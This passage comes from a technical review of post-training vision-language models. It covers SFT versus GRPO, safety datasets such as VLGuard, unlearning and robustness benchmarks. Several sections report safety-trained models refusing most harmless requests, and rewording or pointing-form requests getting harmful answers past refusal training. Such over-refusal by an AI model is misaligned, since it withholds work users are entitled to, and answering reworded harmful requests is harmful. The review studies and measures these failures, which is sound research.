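| SFT, varied rules and reasoning | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| Brief SFT, then GRPO | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts fix the failure that Chu and colleagues reported. The table supports this for face cards worth 5. But under the rule that Chu and colleagues used, where face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raised success only from 0% to 6%, while reasoning raised it to 86%. That rule also requires arithmetic with numbers that the model has not practiced, and a written solution shows how to search for a formula.

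In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, varied prompts mattered more. When the test replaced the four direction words with arbitrary symbols, a Qwen model trained on reasoning alone succeeded 22% of the time. Training on reasoning with varied direction words raised this to 100%, compared with 55% for reinforcement learning.

This also explains why, in Chu and colleagues' experiment with the text card game, the model still failed under the new rule after they added mistakes and feedback to the SFT examples. Every example still used the same card values, so the model did not need to read them during training. The experiment therefore does not rule out the data as the cause.

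The result favors SFT over reinforcement learning less strongly than the title suggests. The reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after the team had trained it on each task with reinforcement learning, so SFT trained the model on solutions that reinforcement learning had helped to produce. The team also picked the checkpoints with the best average on the reported tests. The result doesn't cover images, so it doesn't explain why SFT made the original model worse at reading red cards.

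### Closeness to the model's own answers

Part of the disagreement may come from how much the SFT answers differ from what the model would write itself. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, while SFT can push it toward answers it would almost never give, and the changes this requires can damage other abilities.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on solutions from two sources. Solutions by models from its own family hardly changed its scores on three general tests, while solutions from a different source lowered them more. This may be why Yu and colleagues' SFT models kept their abilities better than Chu and colleagues' did. After SFT on mathematics solutions from its own family, the model's score on five visual tests outside mathematics fell from 69.3% to 67.4%, about the same as with GRPO (67.1%). The SFT model did better than the GRPO model on text-only tests.

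Lu and colleagues found similar damage in a simpler task, naming the object in a photograph. They sorted 10,000 training images into groups by how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the object correctly in eight attempts, then trained copies of the model on equal numbers of images from each group. The table shows accuracy on new photographs and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other art depicting the same kinds of object.

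| Training images | New photographs | Artistic images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Always named correctly | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Sometimes named correctly | 85.5 | 58.7 |
| Never named correctly | 85.3 | 43.3 |

Training on images that the model never named correctly worked as well for ordinary photographs as training on the medium group, but lowered accuracy on art by 14 points. These images also produced much larger gradients, so even a few can have a big effect. When they made up 5% of the training set, accuracy on artistic images was 3.7 points lower than with a set that had none. They may also have hurt the selection methods that favor difficult data, several of which did worse than random selection.

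GRPO avoids this damage automatically, because it learns nothing from images the model never names correctly. Lu and colleagues therefore removed the never-solved examples, about 13.5% of the photographs, from the SFT data. This raised the 7B model's average accuracy after SFT from 57.6% to 62.1% on four unfamiliar test sets, two for naming objects and two for drawing boxes. GRPO on the full data reached 59.5%. SFT's lead over GRPO came mainly from the artistic images, and each method scored higher on one of the two box-drawing tests.

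These experiments used LoRA. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the 7B model scored 28.4% on artistic images after SFT on the full data, compared with 46.7% after GRPO and 46.8% after SFT on medium examples. Chu and colleagues also trained all parameters, so their results may overstate how much a model would forget under SFT with LoRA.

DPO's behavior on unusual data fits the same explanation. Song and colleagues increased the share of examples with very long answers or special reasoning markers, which were rare in the model's earlier training. When such examples made up 80% of the data, the average score after SFT fell from 62.2% to 53.2%, while the score after DPO hardly changed. The OPA-DPO paper had argued that DPO learns little from answers to which the model assigns low probability. That is a drawback when the answers contain useful corrections, but here it may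 have kept the model from copying an unsuitable style.

Staying close to the model's existing behavior cannot be all that matters, because a model trained only to reproduce its usual outputs has little to learn. In the experiment with 6,400 problems, training on solutions from GLM-4.5, an outside model, worked better than training on the student's own correct answers. Card game solutions from a Qwen model also worked well for training Llama. Lin and colleagues found that a penalty keeping the SFT model near its starting point helped less with new rules than varied prompts did.

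Sampling eight answers per problem takes little compute on a small labeled set and shows which examples are likely to cause trouble. Problems the model never solves are useless for GRPO and risky for SFT on bare answers. The model can also learn the most from full solutions to these problems, so it is worth checking their labels for errors and testing the model on unrelated tasks after training.

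## Safety training on a few thousand examples

Lu and colleagues found that training a model on answers it would never give on its own can damage its other abilities. Refusals are often such answers, because a VLM without safety training tends to comply with any request. Training such a model on about 2,000 refusals can make it refuse nearly every harmful request in a standard test. Later studies found that the model may do this without recognizing what is harmful, and may then refuse most harmless requests too.

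### VLGuard: 3,000 requests about 2,000 images

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, built VLGuard, the first public safety dataset for VLMs. They had noticed that instruction tuning with images weakens the safety training of the language model inside a VLM. Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 9.5% of a set of unsafe text questions, while LLaVA answered 26.5%. Removing the unsafe examples that a classifier found in LLaVA's training data lowered LLaVA's rate only to 22.5%.

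The 2,000 training images come from five existing collections, including hateful memes, private photographs and deceptive advertisements. About half of the images are harmful. GPT-4V wrote all the requests and answers. For each harmful image, it wrote one request and a refusal that explains the problem. For each harmless image, it wrote an ordinary question with an answer, and a harmful request with a refusal. This gives about 3,000 examples, two thirds of them refusals.

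The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's instruction data, which took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. Before this training, the model answered 87.5% of harmful requests about harmless images and 72.6% of requests about harmful images. Afterward, it answered 0.9% and 0.2%. Its average on two tests of general ability rose from 61.4 to 62.8.

The 5,000 ordinary examples are part of the label budget, and training without them left the model failing to answer many harmless questions. The original model answered 91% of harmless text questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The model trained on VLGuard alone answered 42%, and adding the ordinary examples raised this to 81%. The tests of general ability did not reveal this problem, since the model trained on VLGuard alone scored 61.6 on them. The ordinary examples could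 be text only, but replacing VLGuard with text-only safety data hardly reduced harmful answers about images.

In another experiment, the team removed all privacy examples from a 500-image subset, and the trained model still refused every request about images that violate privacy. Zong and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training generalizes to new kinds of harm. It could also mean that the model had learned to decide when to refuse without relying on the kind of harm.

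### How a uniform dataset links wording to refusal

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao et al., 2025) argues that this is what happened. When one model writes all the requests from one prompt, harmless and harmful requests tend to begin differently. More than 80% of VLGuard's harmless requests begin with the same question word, and at least one other opening occurs only in harmful requests. The paper calls this link between opening and harmfulness a spurious correlation, because the opening word does not make a request harmful or harmless.

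The table shows the effect with invented words and counts for a dataset of VLGuard's size.

| Opening word | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where" | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| "Give" | 0 | 300 | 100% |
| All others | 200 | 1,500 | 88% |

A model that answers every request beginning with "Where" and refuses all others matches the label in 2,600 of 3,000 cases, or 87%, without using the image or the rest of the request. A model that always refuses would match the label in 67% of cases.

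Such a rule is also easy to learn. Refusals usually start with similar words, so whether the model refuses depends mostly on whether it begins with "I'm sorry". In nearly every example, the opening word of the request helps predict whether the response begins that way. Signs of real harm vary between images, and VLGuard has few examples of some kinds of harm, such as 55 for disinformation. The test set does not reveal the shortcut because GPT-4V wrote its requests in the same way as the training requests.

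To find out what the trained models relied on, Chen and colleagues reworded the test requests while keeping their meaning. The models then answered many harmful requests they had refused before, and refused most of the harmless ones they had answered. Other rewordings of the harmful requests had little effect, and hiding the opening word from the model changed the probability of a refusal in the expected direction. Both results support the explanation. Adding noise or blur to the images changed almost nothing.

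After a single rewording of the harmful requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard still refused 70% of them, while the original model refused 4%. Some of the remaining refusals may reflect real recognition of harm, but they may also depend on other features of the wording.

The same mechanism appears in text-only models. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that language models learn to associate refusal with harmless phrases in harmful training requests, and then refuse ordinary requests that contain those phrases.

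### Unlearning as a remedy

If the link between wording and refusal causes the problem, one solution is to train without refusals. Chen and colleagues adapted two methods of machine unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. The first, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_u}\big[\,\|M_\theta(x) - c\,v\|^2\,\big] + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

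Here $\mathcal{D}_u$ is a set of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's internal representation of a pair $x$ in its early layers. The first term pushes this representation toward a random vector $v$, scaled by $c = 10$, so that later layers receive no meaningful input. The second term, with weight $\gamma = 1.2$, trains the model on harmless examples in the usual way and keeps its representations of them close to the original ones.

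The second method, negative preference optimization (NPO), resembles DPO but uses only rejected examples. It lowers the probability of the harmful text relative to the starting model.

The table gives results in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test requests. For reworded harmful requests, the team tried three versions of each and counted a failure if the model gave a harmful answer to any of them. The last column is the average of the published scores on four general question-answering tests.

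| Training | Harmful answered | Harmful answered, reworded | Harmless refused | Harmless refused, reworded | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 64.1 |
| SFT with VLGuard | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 64.3 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 63.3 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 62.9 |
| RMU, a tenth of the safety data | 7.5 | 22.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 64.3 |

Both unlearning methods let through slightly more of the original harmful requests than SFT but refused slightly fewer of the harmless ones. On the reworded requests, they did far better than SFT on both measures, though general ability fell by about a point. With only a tenth of the safety data, RMU still did much better than SFT on the reworded requests.

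However, RMU hardly teaches the model to refuse. The RMU model refused 5% of the original harmful requests and wrote something irrelevant in response to 94%. This is safe, but a user gets no explanation and may think the model is broken. The low refusal rate also weakens the evidence on harmless requests, because that test counts only refusals. A model that almost never refuses will do well on it even if it sometimes answers with nonsense. The result for NPO is more convincing, since that model refused about half of the harmful requests but few of the harmless ones.

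Unlearning, which Chen and colleagues describe as label-free, needs no written refusals, but someone still has to sort the requests into harmful and harmless. RMU also needs harmful answers, which another language model selected.

### One request with two images

Another solution is to change the data so that wording can't predict the label. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 10,115 pairs in which the same request appears with two images, one that makes it harmful and one that makes it harmless. In the toy table, every opening word would then have equal counts in both columns. An image-editing model made one image in each pair from the other, working both from harmful to harmless and the reverse so that traces of editing wouldn't predict the label either.

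Training combines ordinary DPO with a second term that makes an answer more probable with its own image than with the other image. OPA-DPO has a similar term, but compares the intact image with a masked copy.

Qwen2-VL-7B's average safety score on eight tests rose from 71.5% to 96.9%, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's from 92.0% to 96.4%. The best of four other preference datasets, used after the same initial fine-tuning, brought the two models to 95.5% and 95.3%. The paired images may account for the small lead, but so may the extra training term, which Wu and colleagues used only with their own data.

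ContraSafe-VL has 53,101 examples, but 62% of them are unpaired, so the wording of those may still be informative. Pairing itself does not require such a large dataset. Adding a few hundred pairs to a set like VLGuard would be an easy way to test whether pairing also works on a small scale.

### Refusal of harmless requests

Safety-trained models can refuse harmless requests even when nobody has deliberately reworded them to trigger refusals. Chen and colleagues found that SFT with VLGuard raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate on harmless requests from SPA-VL, another safety dataset, from 15% to 69%. The fine-tuned model refused only 4.5% of VLGuard's own harmless requests, so a team that tested on those alone would have missed the problem.

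*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is the usual test for over-refusal and contains 300 harmless requests, 100 of each of three types. In the first type, something in the image only looks dangerous, such as a model dinosaur in an exhibition. In the second, the image shows harm in order to oppose it, as in a poster against domestic violence. The third type invites an absurd misreading, for instance when a user shows a girl holding a parrot and asks whether it is safe to put it in a cage. Five people reviewed each request, and for 9% of the requests a majority thought an AI could not answer without giving harmful content, so a refusal rate of a few percent is not necessarily a fault.

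*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this test on versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before answering. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-CoT, another reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the models refused. The Qwen3-VL figures are from MOSSBench, and the LLaVA-CoT figures are averages over several tests. Think-in-Safety is a dataset of about 4,400 examples in which a stronger model reasons about safety.

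| Tested by | Model | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | VLGuard | 27.0 | 98.3 |
| Rong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | VLGuard | 21.0 | 95.0 |
| Rong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Think-in-Safety | 21.0 | 64.0 |
| Rong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | SafeGRPO | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Yousaf and colleagues | LLaVA-CoT | VLGuard | 30.7 | 97.4 |
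| Yousaf and colleagues | LLaVA-CoT | Think-in-Safety | 30.7 | 71.7 |
| Yousaf and colleagues | LLaVA-CoT | Safety answers by LLaVA-CoT itself | 30.7 | 55.9 |

After training on VLGuard, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 285 of the 300 harmless requests. Its average on five tests of general ability also fell from 78.0 to 16.9, in contrast to the "almost no cost" reported in 2024. Part of the drop is due to answer format. The model scored 19% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%, and Rong and colleagues note that it had stopped giving answers in the required form. VLGuard's answers contain no reasoning, so they are poorly suited to training a reasoning model. Rong and colleagues also don't say whether they added the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues had found necessary. The 95% refusal rate is best read as a warning about applying an old dataset to a new kind of model, though the similar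 result for LLaVA-CoT suggests that it wasn't specific to one training run.

Safety also improved less than in 2024, because Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was fairly safe to begin with. Its average score on three tests of resistance to harmful requests rose from 89 to 97 out of 100.

Safety training caused fewer refusals of harmless requests when the training answers were closer to the model's own style. Yousaf and colleagues took 4,055 requests from Think-in-Safety and had LLaVA-CoT write the reasoning and answers itself, guiding it toward safety only on the harmful requests. The resulting model was about as safe as one trained on a stronger model's answers and refused fewer harmless requests, though it still refused far more of them than before training.

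SafeGRPO, the method of Rong and colleagues, avoided the increase altogether with about 3,000 requests, some of them from VLGuard. GPT-5 labeled the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe. During training, the model describes the image, gives its own three labels, and then answers or refuses. Its reward is

$$R = F\,(0.5\,T + 0.5\,B)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. $T$ scores the labels and is zero if the model gets the combination wrong. $B$ is 1 if the model labels the combination correctly and then acts accordingly. Suppose a user asks a harmless question about a frightening picture. A model that calls the combination unsafe and refuses gets 0, and one that labels everything correctly and answers gets 1. If it mislabels only the image but still answers, it gets 0.875.

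A needless refusal therefore counts against the model as much as a harmful answer. The trained model averaged 99 on the three safety tests and kept its general ability. Some of the requests came from VLGuard, so its images and questions probably did not cause the refusals in the other experiments. The many written refusals and the way SFT uses them are more likely causes.

### Harmful requests to point at something

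A model may also fail to apply what it has learned about harm when the form of the answer changes. Many VLMs can mark an object with a point or a box, which a robot or a program may then act on. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) presents 15,401 harmful requests in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a location. In one example, a user asks which group of people in a street scene uses drugs. The model answers in words that the picture offers no evidence, but it draws a box when asked to mark the group.

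All five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused pointing requests less often than questions. On VLSU, a test of direct harm, they refused an average of 19% of pointing requests and 63% of questions.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests on similar topics and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. Refusals made up 4% of this set, compared with two thirds of VLGuard. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the harmless requests, Qwen3-VL-8B answered them, and Gemini kept only the correct answers, so the 120 refusals are a small part of the supervision. The table shows the percentage of requests refused before and after training.

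| Test | Relation to the training data | Questions | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm (VLSU) | Same dataset, new items | 78.0 → 92.9 | 9.7 → 96.5 |
| Social bias (BBQ-V) | Same topic, different dataset | 88.8 → 93.0 | 15.0 → 92.8 |
| Robot safety (Asimov-2.0) | New topic | 45.7 → 79.9 | 4.9 → 68.9 |
| Harmless VLSU requests | Same dataset, new items | 0.0 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 3.7 |
| Harmless MOSSBench requests | Different dataset | 15.3 → 24.7 | – |

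Refusal generalized unevenly to robot safety, which the training did not cover. The model refused 97% of pointing requests that would harm a person, 64% of those that would damage property and 59% of those that would damage the robot. Its accuracy on ordinary pointing tasks did not change.

On MOSSBench, the model refused 74 harmless requests, up from 46. Shayegani and colleagues call this modest beside the 95% refused after VLGuard training, although that figure comes from a different version of Qwen3-VL and a different judge. Refusal of the benchmark's harmful counterparts to these requests rose from 73.8% to 85.2%. The increases of 9 points for harmless requests and 11 for harmful ones are almost equal, so on unfamiliar requests the model mostly became more cautious and hardly got better at telling harmful from harmless.

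### What transfers between pointing and answering

To see which data mattered, Shayegani and colleagues retrained Qwen3-VL-8B with parts of the set removed. The harmful requests in this table are from VLSU, and all figures are percentages except the number of refusals.

| Training data | Refusals | Harmful pointing refused | Harmful questions refused | Harmless MOSSBench refused | Pointing accuracy |
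|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.7 | 78.0 | 15.3 | 65.5 |
| Full set | 120 | 96.5 | 92.9 | 24.7 | 65.4 |
| Without safety data in pointing form | 20 | 1.8 | 86.5 | 27.3 | 65.9 |
| Without safety data in question form | 100 | 94.2 | 95.6 | 55.0 | 68.2 |
| Without harmless requests on similar topics | 120 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 91.3 | 65.1 |
| Without ordinary pointing tasks | 120 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 26.3 | 66.7 |

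Shayegani and colleagues conclude that safety training on questions does not transfer to pointing requests, but that safety training on pointing requests does transfer to questions. The first conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. Without pointing requests in the safety data, every pointing request in the training set was answered with a location, so the model could learn never to refuse one. This would explain why it refused fewer pointing requests after training than before. Twenty refusals are also too few to show that more questions would not help.

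The transfer in the other direction has a similar weakness. Without safety data in question form, the model was still trained on refusals written in words, but not on helpful answers in words. It refused 55% of the harmless MOSSBench requests, so part of its improvement on harmful questions probably came from refusing more questions of every kind. In both cases, the model can use the form of the request as a cue for whether to refuse, as it can use the opening word in VLGuard.

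The harmless requests were the only essential component of the training data. Without them, the model refused 91% of MOSSBench and every harmless pointing request in the social-bias test. Removing the 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks made little difference as long as some of the harmless requests were in pointing form. Removing the pointing-form requests as well reduced pointing accuracy to 6.7%. About 1,500 examples, with more than ten harmless requests for each refusal, would therefore have been enough for nearly the same result.

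## Aligned models on altered images and unfamiliar inputs

After safety training, a model may refuse a harmful request but answer it when it is reworded. A user's photograph may also be blurry, sideways or of something missing from the training set. Published experiments don't show that improving a model's alignment score generally makes it more robust to such changes. A few show gains on the specific kind of change the model was trained for.

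Papers use "robustness" for three tests. One adds blur, noise or rotation to the usual images. Another uses images from a new domain, such as paintings after training on photographs. A third sets a new kind of task, such as questions about charts after training on geometry. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well on new photographs but badly on art after SFT on photographs it had never named correctly.

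### VLM-RobustBench: 133 ways to alter an image

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on images altered in 49 ways. It applied 42 of the alterations at low, medium and high severity and the other seven, such as flipping, at a single strength, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. The questions and correct answers were the same in every setting.

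Molmo2-8B had the largest drop, 33.9 points on MMBench after heavy upsampling, which resizes the image and leaves interpolation artifacts. The table gives the average MMBench drop, in points, for the three Qwen3-VL Instruct models.

| Alteration | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
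| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

How bad an altered image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much the alteration lowers a model's score. Heavy JPEG compression barely lowered scores, while light glass blur, which imitates frosted glass by moving nearby pixels around, lowered them by seven points, more than heavy glass blur did. Saxena and colleagues suspect this happens because image encoders cut pictures into patches, and moving pixels disturbs those patches more than changing pixel brightness does. Most light alterations had little effect, with 80% of the combinations of model and alteration at low severity losing at most one point on MMBench.

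The benchmark probably overstates some of the drops, because it keeps the original answers even when altering an image changes the correct one. Inverting the colors lowered scores by 10.1 points on average, but it also turns a red car cyan, so a model that correctly answers "cyan" can be marked wrong. A horizontal flip causes the same problem by swapping left and right.

The benchmark doesn't compare any base model with its aligned version. The nine models in the main comparison were all instruction-tuned, and the only related pairs are the Instruct and Thinking versions of two Qwen3-VL models. The results therefore can't show whether alignment made any of these models more or less robust.

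### Score and drop

A model can score higher than another on altered images even though its accuracy drops more from clean to altered images. The table shows MMMU-Pro accuracy, in percent, before and after heavy upsampling.

| Model | Clean | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 35.2 | 26.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.0 | 26.9 | 23.1 |

On the altered images, the Thinking model is ahead by 0.6 points, or about three questions. Measured by the drop, the Instruct model looks far more robust. But it had little to lose, since it scores 23.8% with no image at all. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide the drop by what the image contributes:

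$$\text{RCE} = \frac{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{altered}}}{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{no image}}}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, and RCE stands for relative corruption error. The Instruct model's RCE on MMMU-Pro is 8.9/11.4, or 78%. On MMBench the same alteration lowered this model's accuracy by 30.2 points, but the image contributes 48.2 points there, so the RCE is only 63%. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B had an RCE of 104% on MMMU-Pro, so it did worse with the upsampled image than with no image.

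The drop in score on altered images is especially misleading on its own after alignment, because training can change how much a model uses the image. A model that answers "yes" to every POPE question has a drop of zero but is useless, because its answers don't depend on the image.

The Thinking model's larger drop does not show that its training made it fragile, because prompting alone can also increase the drop. When Saxena and colleagues asked the Instruct model to reason before answering, with no further training, its clean score rose from 35.2% to 42.0%, and its average drop over all 133 settings rose from about 0.5 to 3.1 points. The Thinking model dropped by an average of 3.8 points to 46%, still well above the Instruct model in either mode.

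### P2-DPO: preference pairs from noisy images

Measuring how training affects robustness requires testing the same model before and after training. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was trained on 5,446 preference pairs made from its own answers. The images and requests came from the RLHF-V dataset, but the team didn't train on that dataset's human corrections.

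The method uses two kinds of pairs. To build the first kind, the team finds the image region that the model attends to most. The chosen answer is what the model writes when it also receives an enlarged view of that region, and the rejected answer is what it writes when the region is partly erased.

For the second kind, the model answers once with the clean image and once with a copy that has Gaussian noise (random changes to each pixel). The team sharpens the clean answer by scoring each candidate word as 1.1 times its score with the clean image minus 0.1 times its score with the noisy one. A word that scores 2.0 with the clean image and 1.0 with the noisy one ends up at 2.1, while a word that scores 2.0 with both stays at 2.0. This favors words that depend on what the noise hides. The team then runs ordinary DPO with the noisy image as input, the sharpened answer as chosen and the answer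 to the noisy copy as rejected. SeVa builds similar pairs but trains with the original image. Training with the noisy image, as P2-DPO does, is a more direct way to make the model robust to noise.

The pairs were made without human labels, and some contain errors. A language model given the RLHF-V answers classified 510 of the 5,733 original pairs as invalid. The team's automatic filter removed 236 of these, so about 5% of the final pairs are still doubtful.

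On POPE, the trained model's F1 was 2.3 points higher than the untrained model's on clean images (87.4 against 85.1) and more than four points higher under moderate noise. More than half of the advantage under noise was therefore already present on clean images, and training reduced the drop caused by noise by only about two points. DPO on the human corrections reached 86.4 on clean images, and the paper shows its results under noise only as a curve. All three models got worse under heavy noise.

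This is causal evidence, since the base model and test are the same, but it is narrow. The test used Gaussian noise, the same kind as in training. For motion blur, Zhang and colleagues show a few correct answers but no scores. Removing the noise pairs lowered F1 to 85.3, and removing the region pairs lowered it to 85.8, but they ran these comparisons only on clean images, so it is unclear which kind of pair helped the model under noise.

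### Other attempts to handle damaged images

Telling the model about the damage would take much less compute than training it. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tried a prompt saying that the image might be degraded and asking the model to rely on shapes and context. Averaged over 15 alterations, the prompt changed the accuracy of three small models by between −0.5 and +0.5 points, no more than would be expected by chance.

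Training can make a model more accurate and reduce how much accuracy it loses under noise. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) compares a LLaVA model with and without training to remove noise from its internal image features. Under strong noise, accuracy on GQA fell from 61.9% to 57.4% without this training and from 63.5% to 60.4% with it. The method changes how the model learns to represent images, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of training on small sets of preferences.

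Training on corrupted inputs doesn't always make a model better at handling them. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models with GRPO on either normal or corrupted inputs, then tested both on corrupted inputs. Their performance dropped by similar amounts on average, although the models trained on corrupted inputs had a much smaller drop on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics.

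### NoisyRollout: noise while the model explores

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also uses noisy images, but mainly to make the model's answers more varied during GRPO training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers each question six times with the clean image and six times with a noisy copy. The method puts all 12 rewards into one group and computes the advantages as usual. The update then treats every answer as if the model had written it for the clean image.

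If the model always solves a problem with the clean image, it learns nothing from that problem in ordinary GRPO. But if three of the six answers to the noisy image are wrong, the group has nine right answers, each with an advantage of +0.58, and three wrong ones, each with −1.73. The model then learns to avoid the mistakes it makes on noisy images.

The noise has to fade during training because the model's answers to very noisy images become less and less like those it would write for clean ones. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on 2,100 geometry problems. The last column averages the scores on HallusionBench and four visual mathematics tests.

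| Training | New geometry problems | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| NoisyRollout, constant noise | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| NoisyRollout, fading noise | 54.9 | 59.2 |

NoisyRollout's lead over GRPO on the five tests was 1.1 points after training on 6,400 problems from another dataset, and 0.8 points for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the 2,100 geometry problems.

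The gain also depends on the amount of noise. The published result uses a starting strength of 500. At 550, accuracy on new geometry problems fell to 39.6%, and at 600 training broke down. Liu and colleagues compare these settings on the test benchmarks, so they used test labels to choose the value unless they had fixed it beforehand.

Part of the improvement on HallusionBench makes up for points the untrained model lost when prompted to reason first. That model scored 71.2% when it answered directly and 64.6% when it had to reason first. NoisyRollout scored 72.1%, which is 7.5 points above the untrained model's reasoning score but less than a point above its direct-answer score. Ordinary GRPO scored 69.8%, below the direct-answer score.

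These tests use new tasks with ordinary images. The main experiments don't include damaged images, and the method may not help with them, because the image encoder was frozen and the updates never used a noisy image as input. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) describes a later variant that adds noise to the model's hidden states instead of the image.

*Revisiting Visual Understanding in Multimodal Reasoning through a Lens of Image Perturbation* (2025) takes a simpler approach, replacing the training image with an altered copy in SFT, DPO or GRPO. The model learns from the altered input itself, as in P2-DPO.

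### Misleading captions

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) paired images with captions that suggested a wrong answer, such as one saying that an object faces the camera when it doesn't. They tested five public models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning.

On five tests of spatial reasoning without misleading captions, the starting model averaged 72.4%, and the five models derived from it averaged between 68.7% and 72.3%. Misleading captions lowered the scores further. Adding "but I could be wrong" to the caption helped, while offering "I'm not sure" as an answer generally did not, so the models were being misled and not just forced to guess.

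The five models differ in their training data and methods, so Zhao and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on about 47,000 questions about space and counting, with and without 2,100 geometry problems. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose, but the models remained vulnerable to false captions. In a third run, they added text to 40% of the spatial and counting questions, divided equally among true captions, false captions, correct first steps of reasoning, and incorrect first steps. This model did nearly as well with false captions as without them.

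The training data includes true captions because, if every caption were false, the model could learn to reject captions without using the image, much as models used VLGuard's wording as a cue for when to refuse.

The training helped less when the false statement came at the start of the model's own reasoning. A trained model could also still argue for one option and then choose another. A reward for consistency fixed this, but combining it with the added captions made training unstable. The experiment shows that training can make a model robust to misleading text, but it used far more than a few thousand examples.

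### Preference training on harder questions

In *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026), "distribution shift" refers to the training data. Xu first fine-tuned a model with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 decoder on a broad set of image tasks, then used DPO on harder examples derived from that set, with questions about hidden objects, unclear text and spatial relations. Some questions had a false premise, such as one about a car in an empty garage. For these, the chosen answer questioned the premise and the rejected answer accepted it.

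Three AI judges compared answers from the trained model and the baseline in about 839 cases. GPT-4o preferred the trained model 276 times and the baseline 207 times. The counts were 316 to 256 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 317 to 265 for Llama 4 Maverick. These leads are probably not due to chance, but the second stage was designed to favor longer answers, and the judges may like added detail.

Xu's second stage used 50,000 to 120,000 pairs, so it isn't a small-data result. Xu also doesn't compare clean and altered versions of the same images. The test set includes some photographs redrawn in a watercolor style, which could have tested the model on a new domain, but Xu doesn't report separate scores for them.

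### Predicting errors from the cues a model trusts

A team choosing among existing models may only need to know which one will do best on its own images. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, try to predict this for questions about whether an object is present. Their score for a model $f$ is

$$\hat e_f = e_f + \sum_j R_{fj}\, d_j$$

where $e_f$ is its error on ordinary labeled questions, $R_{fj}$ is how much its error rises when cue $j$ suggests the wrong answer, and $d_j$ is the estimated share of the new questions on which that cue misleads.

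One such cue is the scene. To measure how much a model relies on it, Mohammad and Younis take 100 labeled images, erase an object from each while leaving the objects that usually appear with it, and ask the model whether the erased object is there. They subtract the model's error on an unrelated absent object from its error on the erased one. This control separates reliance on the scene from a general tendency to say "yes". RLHF-V's test of objects guessed from the scene had no such control.

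Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 0.30, and model B has an ordinary error of 12% and a reliance of 0.05. If the scene misleads on 10% of the new questions, the predicted errors are 8% for A and 12.5% for B. If it misleads on 80%, the predicted errors are 29% for A and 16% for B, so B is the better choice.

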